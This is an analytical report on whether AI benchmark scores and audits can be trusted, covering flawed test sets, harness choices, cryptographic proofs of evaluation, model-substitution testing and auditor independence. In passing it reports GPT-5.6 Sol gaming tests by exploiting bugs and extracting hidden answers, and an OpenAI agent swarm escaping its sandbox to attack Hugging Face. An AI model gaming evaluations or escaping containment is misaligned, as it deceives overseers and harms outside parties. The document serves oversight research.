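The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which were those its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Problems with unfair tests are much more likely to fall in that group. If the other 362 problems are all sound, the rate for the whole set is 82 in 500, or about 16%. The true rate may be higher, because models pass tests that are too lenient, so most problems with such tests would be among those OpenAI didn't audit.

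Even a 16% share of faulty problems is enough to make comparisons between leading models unreliable. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score about 84%, and the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

Repeated runs by other laboratories wouldn't have revealed the faults, because every laboratory would have used the same hidden tests, which would have rejected the same correct fixes. This common-mode failure would have produced close agreement that looked like confirmation. Rerunning a test can expose an invented score or a wrong setting, but somebody has to read the test alongside the problem description to find out whether it is unfair. OpenAI had at least six engineers do this for each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

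One clue did come from running a model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, a Claude model and a Gemini model about the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so those tasks were evidently in their training data. Separate runs at the three companies wouldn't have exposed this either, since all three models had this unfair advantage.

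OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming a test on which its progress had slowed. But the test problems are public, so anyone can check OpenAI's examples, and OpenAI was criticising a set it had curated itself.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later retracted that advice too. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the test's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. After AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all 731 tasks are broken, which is between the two results, although the 445 tasks that the filter passed didn't get the same scrutiny.

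The best model had passed 80.3% of these tasks. If only 70% are sound, the broken tasks it passed make up at least a tenth of all the tasks. Some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes. Some models may also have found the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

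Keeping the questions secret makes that kind of copying harder, but it also means fewer people can spot mistakes. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, is almost entirely private. In May 2026, its maker, Epoch AI, posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which gives the final count, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June, a total of 42% of the original 350. Unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, this figure is a share of the whole set. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so the secrecy doesn't apply equally to all the companies that compete on it.

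### One model, several scores

Even with a sound test, someone has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness, with cheating defined by METR as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

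METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

All three rules are open to objection. Marking every cheat as a failure may underrate a model that could have done some of the tasks honestly, while marking it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. Under any of the rules, cheating that METR fails to notice still counts as success. METR published all three estimates, so readers can see that the choice of rule changes the result more than twentyfold.

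A score can also depend heavily on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports two headline scores for the same model in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same plain interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

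| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but that explains very little of the gap. Astra scored higher at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it.

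OpenAI had already found a similar effect in its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and its oldest messages once the record grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support its explanation.

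Both harnesses are defensible. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare companies on equal terms, and OpenAI argues that the other settings are closer to how people use its products. A customer whose software discards the model's reasoning between requests should probably expect performance closer to the lower score. Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake, though. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

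### Evidence that the test took place

So far the customer has only the testers' word that they ran the test as described. If the test and the model's weights are public, anyone can check the result by repeating the test. If both are private, the developer doesn't want to share the weights because someone might copy them, and the auditor doesn't want to share the questions because the developer might train on them.

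*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted hardware to get around this. The hardware first signs a statement identifying the software it is running, so that both sides can check it. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and test code. The hardware decrypts everything in isolation, runs the test, and signs a statement that links the score to the digests of the model, the code and the questions. This statement goes into a transparency log. Neither side sees the other's secrets, and the developer can't secretly improve the score afterwards.

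The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud with an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The isolated machine had no graphics processor and little memory, so the researchers compressed the model to four bits per weight. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. A test with a million tokens of output would take over six days instead of about 83 minutes. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. The paper's introduction gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but its table lists that ratio for an ordinary processor without the isolation. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable graphics processors to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use, though they haven't built one.

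An audit of the compressed model is also weak evidence about the full model, because the hardware can certify that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed model got 51.4% right and the full model 58.9%.

The customer also has to trust the hardware's maker. Repeating the audit on hardware from several makers would make a forged score less likely, but the weights and questions could then leak from more places. The hardware will also still sign the result if the test code contains a mistake, such as a setting that lets the model reach the internet when it shouldn't.

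A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) describe a way to do this in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer publishes a digest of the secret weights, runs the test normally, and then proves for every question that weights with that digest gave the stated answer. The developer can publish all these proofs together, which reveals the model's answers, or combine them into a single proof that reveals only the final score.

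Anyone could check one of these proofs in under three seconds, but producing one took 46 minutes for a toy language model with 250,000 weights. Each output token needs a separate proof, so proving a 100-token answer would take 77 hours if the developer made the proofs one after another.

Later systems are far faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed one of them, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a single inference by a 7-billion-weight model. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-weight model would take about 18 days to prove, after 23 days of preparation, but that estimate assumes every token needs its own full proof. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves a whole sequence of 4,096 tokens at once, for a 32-billion-weight model, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Each proof costs about 6.4 cents, so proving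 a test with 1,000 answers of that length would cost about $64 and take about 26 hours.

| System | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 46 minutes per token | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds per inference | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, as Solberg describes it | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

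The speed of Solberg's system comes with two drawbacks. The system replaces the model's ordinary arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic to avoid rounding differences between machines, and the converted model's top choice for the next token matches the original's only 86.3% of the time. Quality may not suffer much, since two other models that Solberg converted stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original scores on standard tests. But the proof describes the converted model, so a company would also have to serve that version to its customers. The proofs also leak a little information about the weights, and about 20,000 of them could reveal a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends the system for models whose weights are already public, where a customer may still want to know whether a hosting company is running the model it claims to run.

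Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and handles a much larger model. According to Solberg, whose own system competes with it, FlashProve checks only one token per proof by default, and it accepts an answer as complete even if the company has cut it short.

Some researchers save time by checking only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the company commits to every intermediate value, then reveals only those along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, but checking one path does not directly verify the values elsewhere. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the calculations for a sample of the model's layers and has been run on a model with 70 billion weights, though only once.

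None of these methods can fix a bad test. A developer who trained a model on the test answers could still produce a valid proof of its score. A developer could also test 20 versions of a model and publish a proof only for the best, unless the rules require it to register each attempt in advance.

### Whether customers get the model that was tested

A proved score applies to one file of weights, and outside assessors often test a different file from the one customers will use. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that assessors get early checkpoints before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Removing safeguards makes sense when the aim is to find out what a model can do, but if the company continues training after the tests, the results may no longer apply. METR had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, but only through OpenAI's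 interface, so it had to take OpenAI's word for which weights it was testing.

After release, the company that runs a model can save money by compressing it further or by sending some requests to a smaller one. The customer sees only text and would find either change hard to detect.

If the company cooperates, it can attach evidence to its model's answers. Schnabl and colleagues propose that the model keep running in trusted hardware after the audit. The hardware signs each answer together with the prompt and the model's digest and audit score. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) instead uses zero-knowledge proofs to check each answer against a commitment the company published beforehand.

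The company may not need to prove every answer. South and colleagues suggest that it answer immediately and prove an answer only if a customer challenges it. If the company uses a substitute model for one answer in ten and can't foresee the challenges, 30 random challenges have a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, of catching it. The company has to record the random choices behind each answer, or it won't be able to prove even the answers that came from the promised model.

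An outsider with a trusted copy of the model can use *model equality testing*, a statistical method that doesn't require the company's help. The tester sends the same prompts to the copy and to the company's interface, and measures how far the two sets of answers differ. If they differ by more than chance and ordinary rounding can explain, the interface is probably serving something else.

Suppose a company claims to run a public model in its original form but has switched to a version that, like Solberg's, picks a different next token 13.7% of the time. A tester sends 100 unrelated passages, asks for the most likely next token after each, and flags the company if five or more differ from the trusted copy's. Suppose also that rounding on an honest company's machines causes one mismatch in 100. If the mismatches are independent, the test will flag an honest company about 0.3% of the time and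 the dishonest one 99.9% of the time.

Such a high detection rate depends on the company using the substitute for every request. If it uses the substitute for only one request in ten, the expected number of mismatches falls from about 14 to just over two, and the same test catches it only 8% of the time. With 1,000 passages and an alarm at 20 mismatches, the tester would catch it about three-quarters of the time, with roughly the same risk as before of accusing an honest company.

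Testing more passages doesn't help if the company can recognise the test. It could send anything that looks like a test to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one, so the tester should use prompts that resemble ordinary traffic and spread them over time and several accounts. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, because a company may add standing instructions or filters that change the answers without changing the weights. The test is nearly useless for detecting a well-made backdoor, because the tester doesn't know the trigger.

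A substitution is easier to detect when the verifier can check more than the text. Solberg describes TOPLOC, a method in which the company supplies a digest of features of the model's activations. A verifier who has the weights can repeat the calculation and check whether the resulting features are close enough to the company's. Like the comparison of answers, this requires a trusted copy of the model.

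Customers of a closed model don't have a copy of the tested weights. They can save answers from the interface and compare them with next month's, which may show that something has changed but not whether either version is the one the evaluators tested. To find that out, someone outside the company would need access to the tested weights and to the machines that serve customers.

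## What makes an outside auditor's findings credible?

Customers who rely on an outside auditor trust the auditor instead of the company. This helps only if the auditor can find problems and has no reason to hide them. In practice, this requires competence, access, independence, freedom to publish, and someone to check the auditor. An audit can fail if any one of these is missing.

Incompetent auditors miss real faults or report imaginary ones. The team in the sandbagging game at the UK's AI Security Institute had no reason to flatter anyone but still misjudged four of the five models at first. Auditing a leading AI company also takes knowledge of computer security, biological weapons and corporate governance, and few organisations have all three. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility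 for the whole result.

A competent auditor with too little access may examine the wrong model. AI companies keep many models, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wide permissions. An auditor can correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled without hearing of a riskier model that only employees use.

An auditor who isn't independent may find a fault and leave it out of the report, because the client could hire someone else next year. Paying the same fee whatever the result doesn't fully solve this because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the auditor may still fear losing future work or access.

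Reports from honest, capable auditors can still mislead the public if the company decides which ones to release. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw that each auditor has an 80% chance of finding, and the company hires five. If they work independently, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The company can then publish that auditor's clean report and keep the others secret. If auditors had to register each audit before starting, readers could at least see how many reports were missing.

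Finally, somebody has to check the auditor's work, because readers usually can't tell a careful audit from a careless or invented one. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors could lose their certificates for reporting falsely, but the regulator rarely checked their reports, and many were false.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. They borrow the idea from accounting, where a reviewer states whether the assurance is "limited" or "reasonable". Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would get more work if developers took the paper's advice. The costs and dates below are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026.

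| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasible? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, through an interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about its training, its procedures and its other systems | Yes, and early pilots exist | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of training data and logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | By mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
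| AAL-3, high | The internals of all models, all training data, and any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring over several years | That the monitoring works, the hardware is sound, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very difficult; early 2027 at best | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, inspections at short notice, and samples of hardware to take apart | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or a flaw in well-studied cryptography | Not yet; late 2027 at best | Several million dollars a year |

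At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This finding is useful, but it covers one system for a short time. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, uses statistical tests to check that the audited model is the one in service, and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting in the areas the auditor samples. A company that wanted to deceive the auditor could still hide a whole model outside those areas.

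AAL-3 makes this much harder, partly through *compute accounting*, in which the auditor compares the computing power a company has with the work it says it did. Small gaps still matter. A company with 100,000 processors must account for 72 million processor-hours over 30 days. If its records leave 2% of those hours unexplained, the gap is 1.44 million processor-hours, slightly more than it took to train and evaluate the first 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model.

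Brundage and colleagues say only AAL-4 can rule out material deception, because at every lower level the auditor has to trust some source of information. An auditor can verify every document the company provides and still miss one it withheld. At AAL-3, a company could defeat the audit by corrupting the monitoring, so auditors at AAL-4 treat the monitoring as suspect too. Several teams with no shared dependencies check the same claims, specialists destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering, and employees can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. AAL-4 is meant for parties that don't trust each other, such as the United States and China in an agreement on AI safety.

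"Rule out" is a little strong even here. The paper's detailed description says that auditors would detect violations quickly enough to prevent significant harm, but that no verification system gives an absolute guarantee.

Reaching AAL-4 will take research on how auditors can establish that they have seen everything relevant, follow systems that change daily, and inspect secrets without leaking them. The paper's list of tools includes hardware that attests to what it ran, proofs of training, and record-keeping software whose correctness anyone can verify mathematically. Late 2027 looks optimistic, because nobody has yet demonstrated a way to verify the main training of a leading model without trusting something under the developer's control.

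An audit can also go out of date as soon as the company gives its model a new tool or loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to list the model version and settings it depends on, and to expire when these change materially. They would check things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically.

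### How much of a model evaluators should see

A separate proposal, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), deals with the narrower job of testing one model for dangerous abilities. It aims to clarify the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The paper considers what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have, and then defines three access levels. *Grey-box* access, part of the middle level, gives evaluators a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.

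| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit | Matching term in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box, including the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result | "More innovative" |

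The last column is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, which they expect may change as practice improves.

AL3 and AAL-3 are levels on different scales. The AL scale describes what access evaluators get, whereas the AAL scale describes how far readers can rely on a conclusion about a company. An evaluator could have full white-box access to one model for a month and learn nothing about the company's other models or whether its managers follow their own safety policy. The lowest levels don't correspond either, because AAL-1 includes the model's raw scores for possible next words, which are closely related to the probabilities that Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box.

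Deeper access and more time help evaluators avoid underestimating or overstating a model's dangers. If they can test only the released product, they may mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge when a filter is hiding a dangerous ability. With too little time, they can't rerun a faulty test and may overstate a danger. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week each to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

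The main argument against giving evaluators deeper access is security. Evaluators can work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it outputs, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan an attack. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry secrets from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms, and interfaces that let evaluators analyse a model without copying its weights, but they acknowledge that companies may lack the staff to set these up.

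### The experiment in Gujarat

Better access doesn't make an auditor report what they find. The best evidence on what does make auditors report honestly comes from a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit from a certified firm that they chose and paid. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet plants and auditors told the researchers that a report cost as little as $200–300. Plants under the old rules that reported a payment paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all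 the measurements.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and picked 233 at random for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these *back-checks* would happen but not where.
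- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. It ranged from $700 for the least accurate quarter of auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in the air, and 73% of the auditors' readings were just below it, between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

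Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some continued, since 39% of the particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so better firms joining the scheme can't alone explain the improvement.

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules, mainly because of cleaner waste water. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the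 limit, but in under 10% of cases just above it. The average reduction is also sensitive to extremely high readings at a few plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because auditors could take higher pay without reporting more accurately if nobody checked them, and checks would deter them less if a reputation for leniency still won clients. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus itself helped, though that comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

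### What carries over to AI

The same firms reported more honestly when the plant no longer chose or paid them, and this is the finding most relevant to AI. Hiring reputable evaluators may not be enough if developers can replace them at will.

Back-checks, in which a second team repeats an auditor's measurements, are harder to apply to AI models. A college could sample the same pipe with the same equipment, so a large mismatch was strong evidence of a bad report. But two honest evaluations of an AI model can differ widely. METR's estimates of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating. Before an oversight body could tie auditors' pay to accuracy, it would need tests that produce similar results when a second team repeats them.

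Random checks also work better when auditors do many audits. If an auditor falsifies reports on ten plants and each has a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one check is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An auditor who falsifies reports on three AI companies would have only a 49% chance of being checked. With so few leading developers, an oversight body would probably have to repeat part of every audit.

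Random assignment is harder to use for AI audits for a similar reason. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could measure a plant's pollution in a day, whereas an AI auditor may need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods when getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

The Gujarat factories also faced numerical pollution limits and a regulator that had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten the year before. According to Brundage and colleagues, most AI rules require companies to have a safety policy but barely specify how good it must be. An honest report may change little if nobody is obliged to act on it. The Gujarat reforms dealt with auditors who knew how to measure pollution but didn't always do it, so they don't help evaluators who don't yet know how to find a hidden fault.

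### What happened in finance

Finance has relied on outside auditors for much longer than AI has, and its record is mixed. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Andersen's customers then left. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, accepts that Andersen's reputation suffered as theory predicts, but argues that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000.

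Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid a credit-rating agency to rate each bundle. If one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to another. Scholl points out that the agencies were following their incentives, since refusing would have lost them business immediately, while any penalty for agreeing was about a decade away and too small to threaten them. Research cited by Duflo and colleagues supports this. When one agency was paid by the companies it rated and another by investors, their ratings differed more if the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

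After Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Each year, it examines a selection of audits and reports how many had significant deficiencies. In the figures below for the four largest firms, the 2025 numbers come from Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026), and the rest come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025).

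| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected audits with significant deficiencies | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

At one of the four, Ernst & Young, the number fell from 18 of 64 audits to three of 64 in one year, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of this happening by chance at one in 6,000, so either the firms got better or the inspections changed.

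Outsiders can't easily tell which. According to Ellis (2026), the regulator's leadership has changed and its budget has shrunk over the past year, under pressure from the Trump administration to deregulate, which gives some reason to suspect softer inspections. But inspectors still found deficiencies in about a third of the audits they examined at each of the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that they also faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they inspected, so they can't have stopped looking for problems altogether.

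There are other reasons to read the percentages with care. A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, adds that the inspected audits may not be typical and that results may not be comparable between years.

Some of the most useful findings stay secret because, as the PCAOB's report on KPMG explains, the regulator can by law publish criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months (PCAOB, 2026). In September, the regulator released withheld parts of two earlier reports for this reason (PCAOB, 2026). This rule gives firms a strong incentive to fix problems, but investors may spend a year relying on a firm whose faults the regulator already knows about.

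### Licensing, paying and supervising AI auditors

Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, proposes a market of licensed verifiers. The government would set outcome-based safety standards and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers who opted in would get some protection from lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar scheme in 2023.

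Scholl objects that the verifiers would compete for the developers' business, so they would do the minimum the government demanded, as quickly and cheaply as possible. People who buy a building want strict fire rules because they don't want it to burn down, but buyers of AI may prefer a lenient verifier, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

Supporters reply that a verifier would lose its licence if it failed to ensure that its clients met the standards, and that competition would push verifiers to find better ways of measuring safety. They also hope that separating technical findings from political decisions would protect the findings. Scholl doubts this, noting that evidence that vaccines are safe hasn't kept them out of politics. The threat of losing a licence is convincing for failures that show up quickly, but much weaker for rare disasters, since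 a lenient verifier could earn fees for years before one happened.

Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. The Gujarat experiment suggests a compromise. Auditors there couldn't compete for individual plants, but the more accurate ones earned more. A similar scheme could reward AI verifiers who find faults that others miss, if an oversight body could measure this reliably.

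Brundage and colleagues would also keep auditing mostly private, but they want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would accredit auditors, repeat some of their work, and fine or expel those whose work was poor. They recommend drawing many of its board members from outside the AI and auditing industries and giving several governments the power to appoint and remove members. The PCAOB's recent troubles strengthen the case for involving several governments, since a body that depends on one government can change course when that government does.

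Even with an oversight body, an auditor still has a financial interest in pleasing the client. Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that earned equal amounts from five AI companies would get 20% from each, so Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher threshold. They also call for urgent research on alternatives to having the client pay, with progress by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they would require the money to come from another source. One option is a central pool, as in Gujarat. Researchers raised the money there for a two-year study, but a permanent pool would need steady funding, perhaps from a levy on developers, and someone independent of the developers to spend it.

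Government inspectors don't have to please clients, and early testing by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found problems that developers fixed before release. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. They still expect AAL-4 audits to need government involvement, because private firms lack the legal authority to enforce the rules and can't see national-security information on their own.

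## What access and independence do evaluators have now?

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems or staff. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would also host them and give them "employee-like access". No law required either company to do this. Until then, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, AI companies had brought in outside evaluators only after the last stages of training, shortly before release. Evaluators who arrive that late can't observe the training or see how the model behaves during the weeks when only employees use it.

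The pledges left the details open. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* on 30 September 2026. The paper calls embedded evaluations a good first step that "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and critics objected that Accenture is also a business partner of Anthropic. A partner that reports something embarrassing risks losing other business as well as the audit fee, so the conflict of interest may be worse than the one in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors.

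### Before the November agreements

OpenAI had worked with outside evaluators for years, and the terms of three projects in the summer of 2026 give a baseline for judging the new ones.

In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI provided the model's raw chain of thought, a version without the usual safeguards, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. But METR could not publish its post until OpenAI's communications and legal staff approved it. A year earlier, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it paid some outside consultants but never made payment depend on what they found. That rule is sensible, but it does little for readers if the company can block a report.

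The second project gave evaluators more access but let them publish little. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

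The third was METR's unpaid investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total.

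They learned a good deal in that time. METR's August report describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. It concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

Reading 70,000 items at one minute each would take almost 1,170 hours, but three people working eight hours a day for six days have only 144. The researchers therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt said later that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A count of messages is easy to check, but the conclusion about the purpose of the attack is less secure because it depends on interpreting material that three people couldn't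 have read in full.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire makes tools for reading models' internals. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. How much access each evaluator gets depends on its task.

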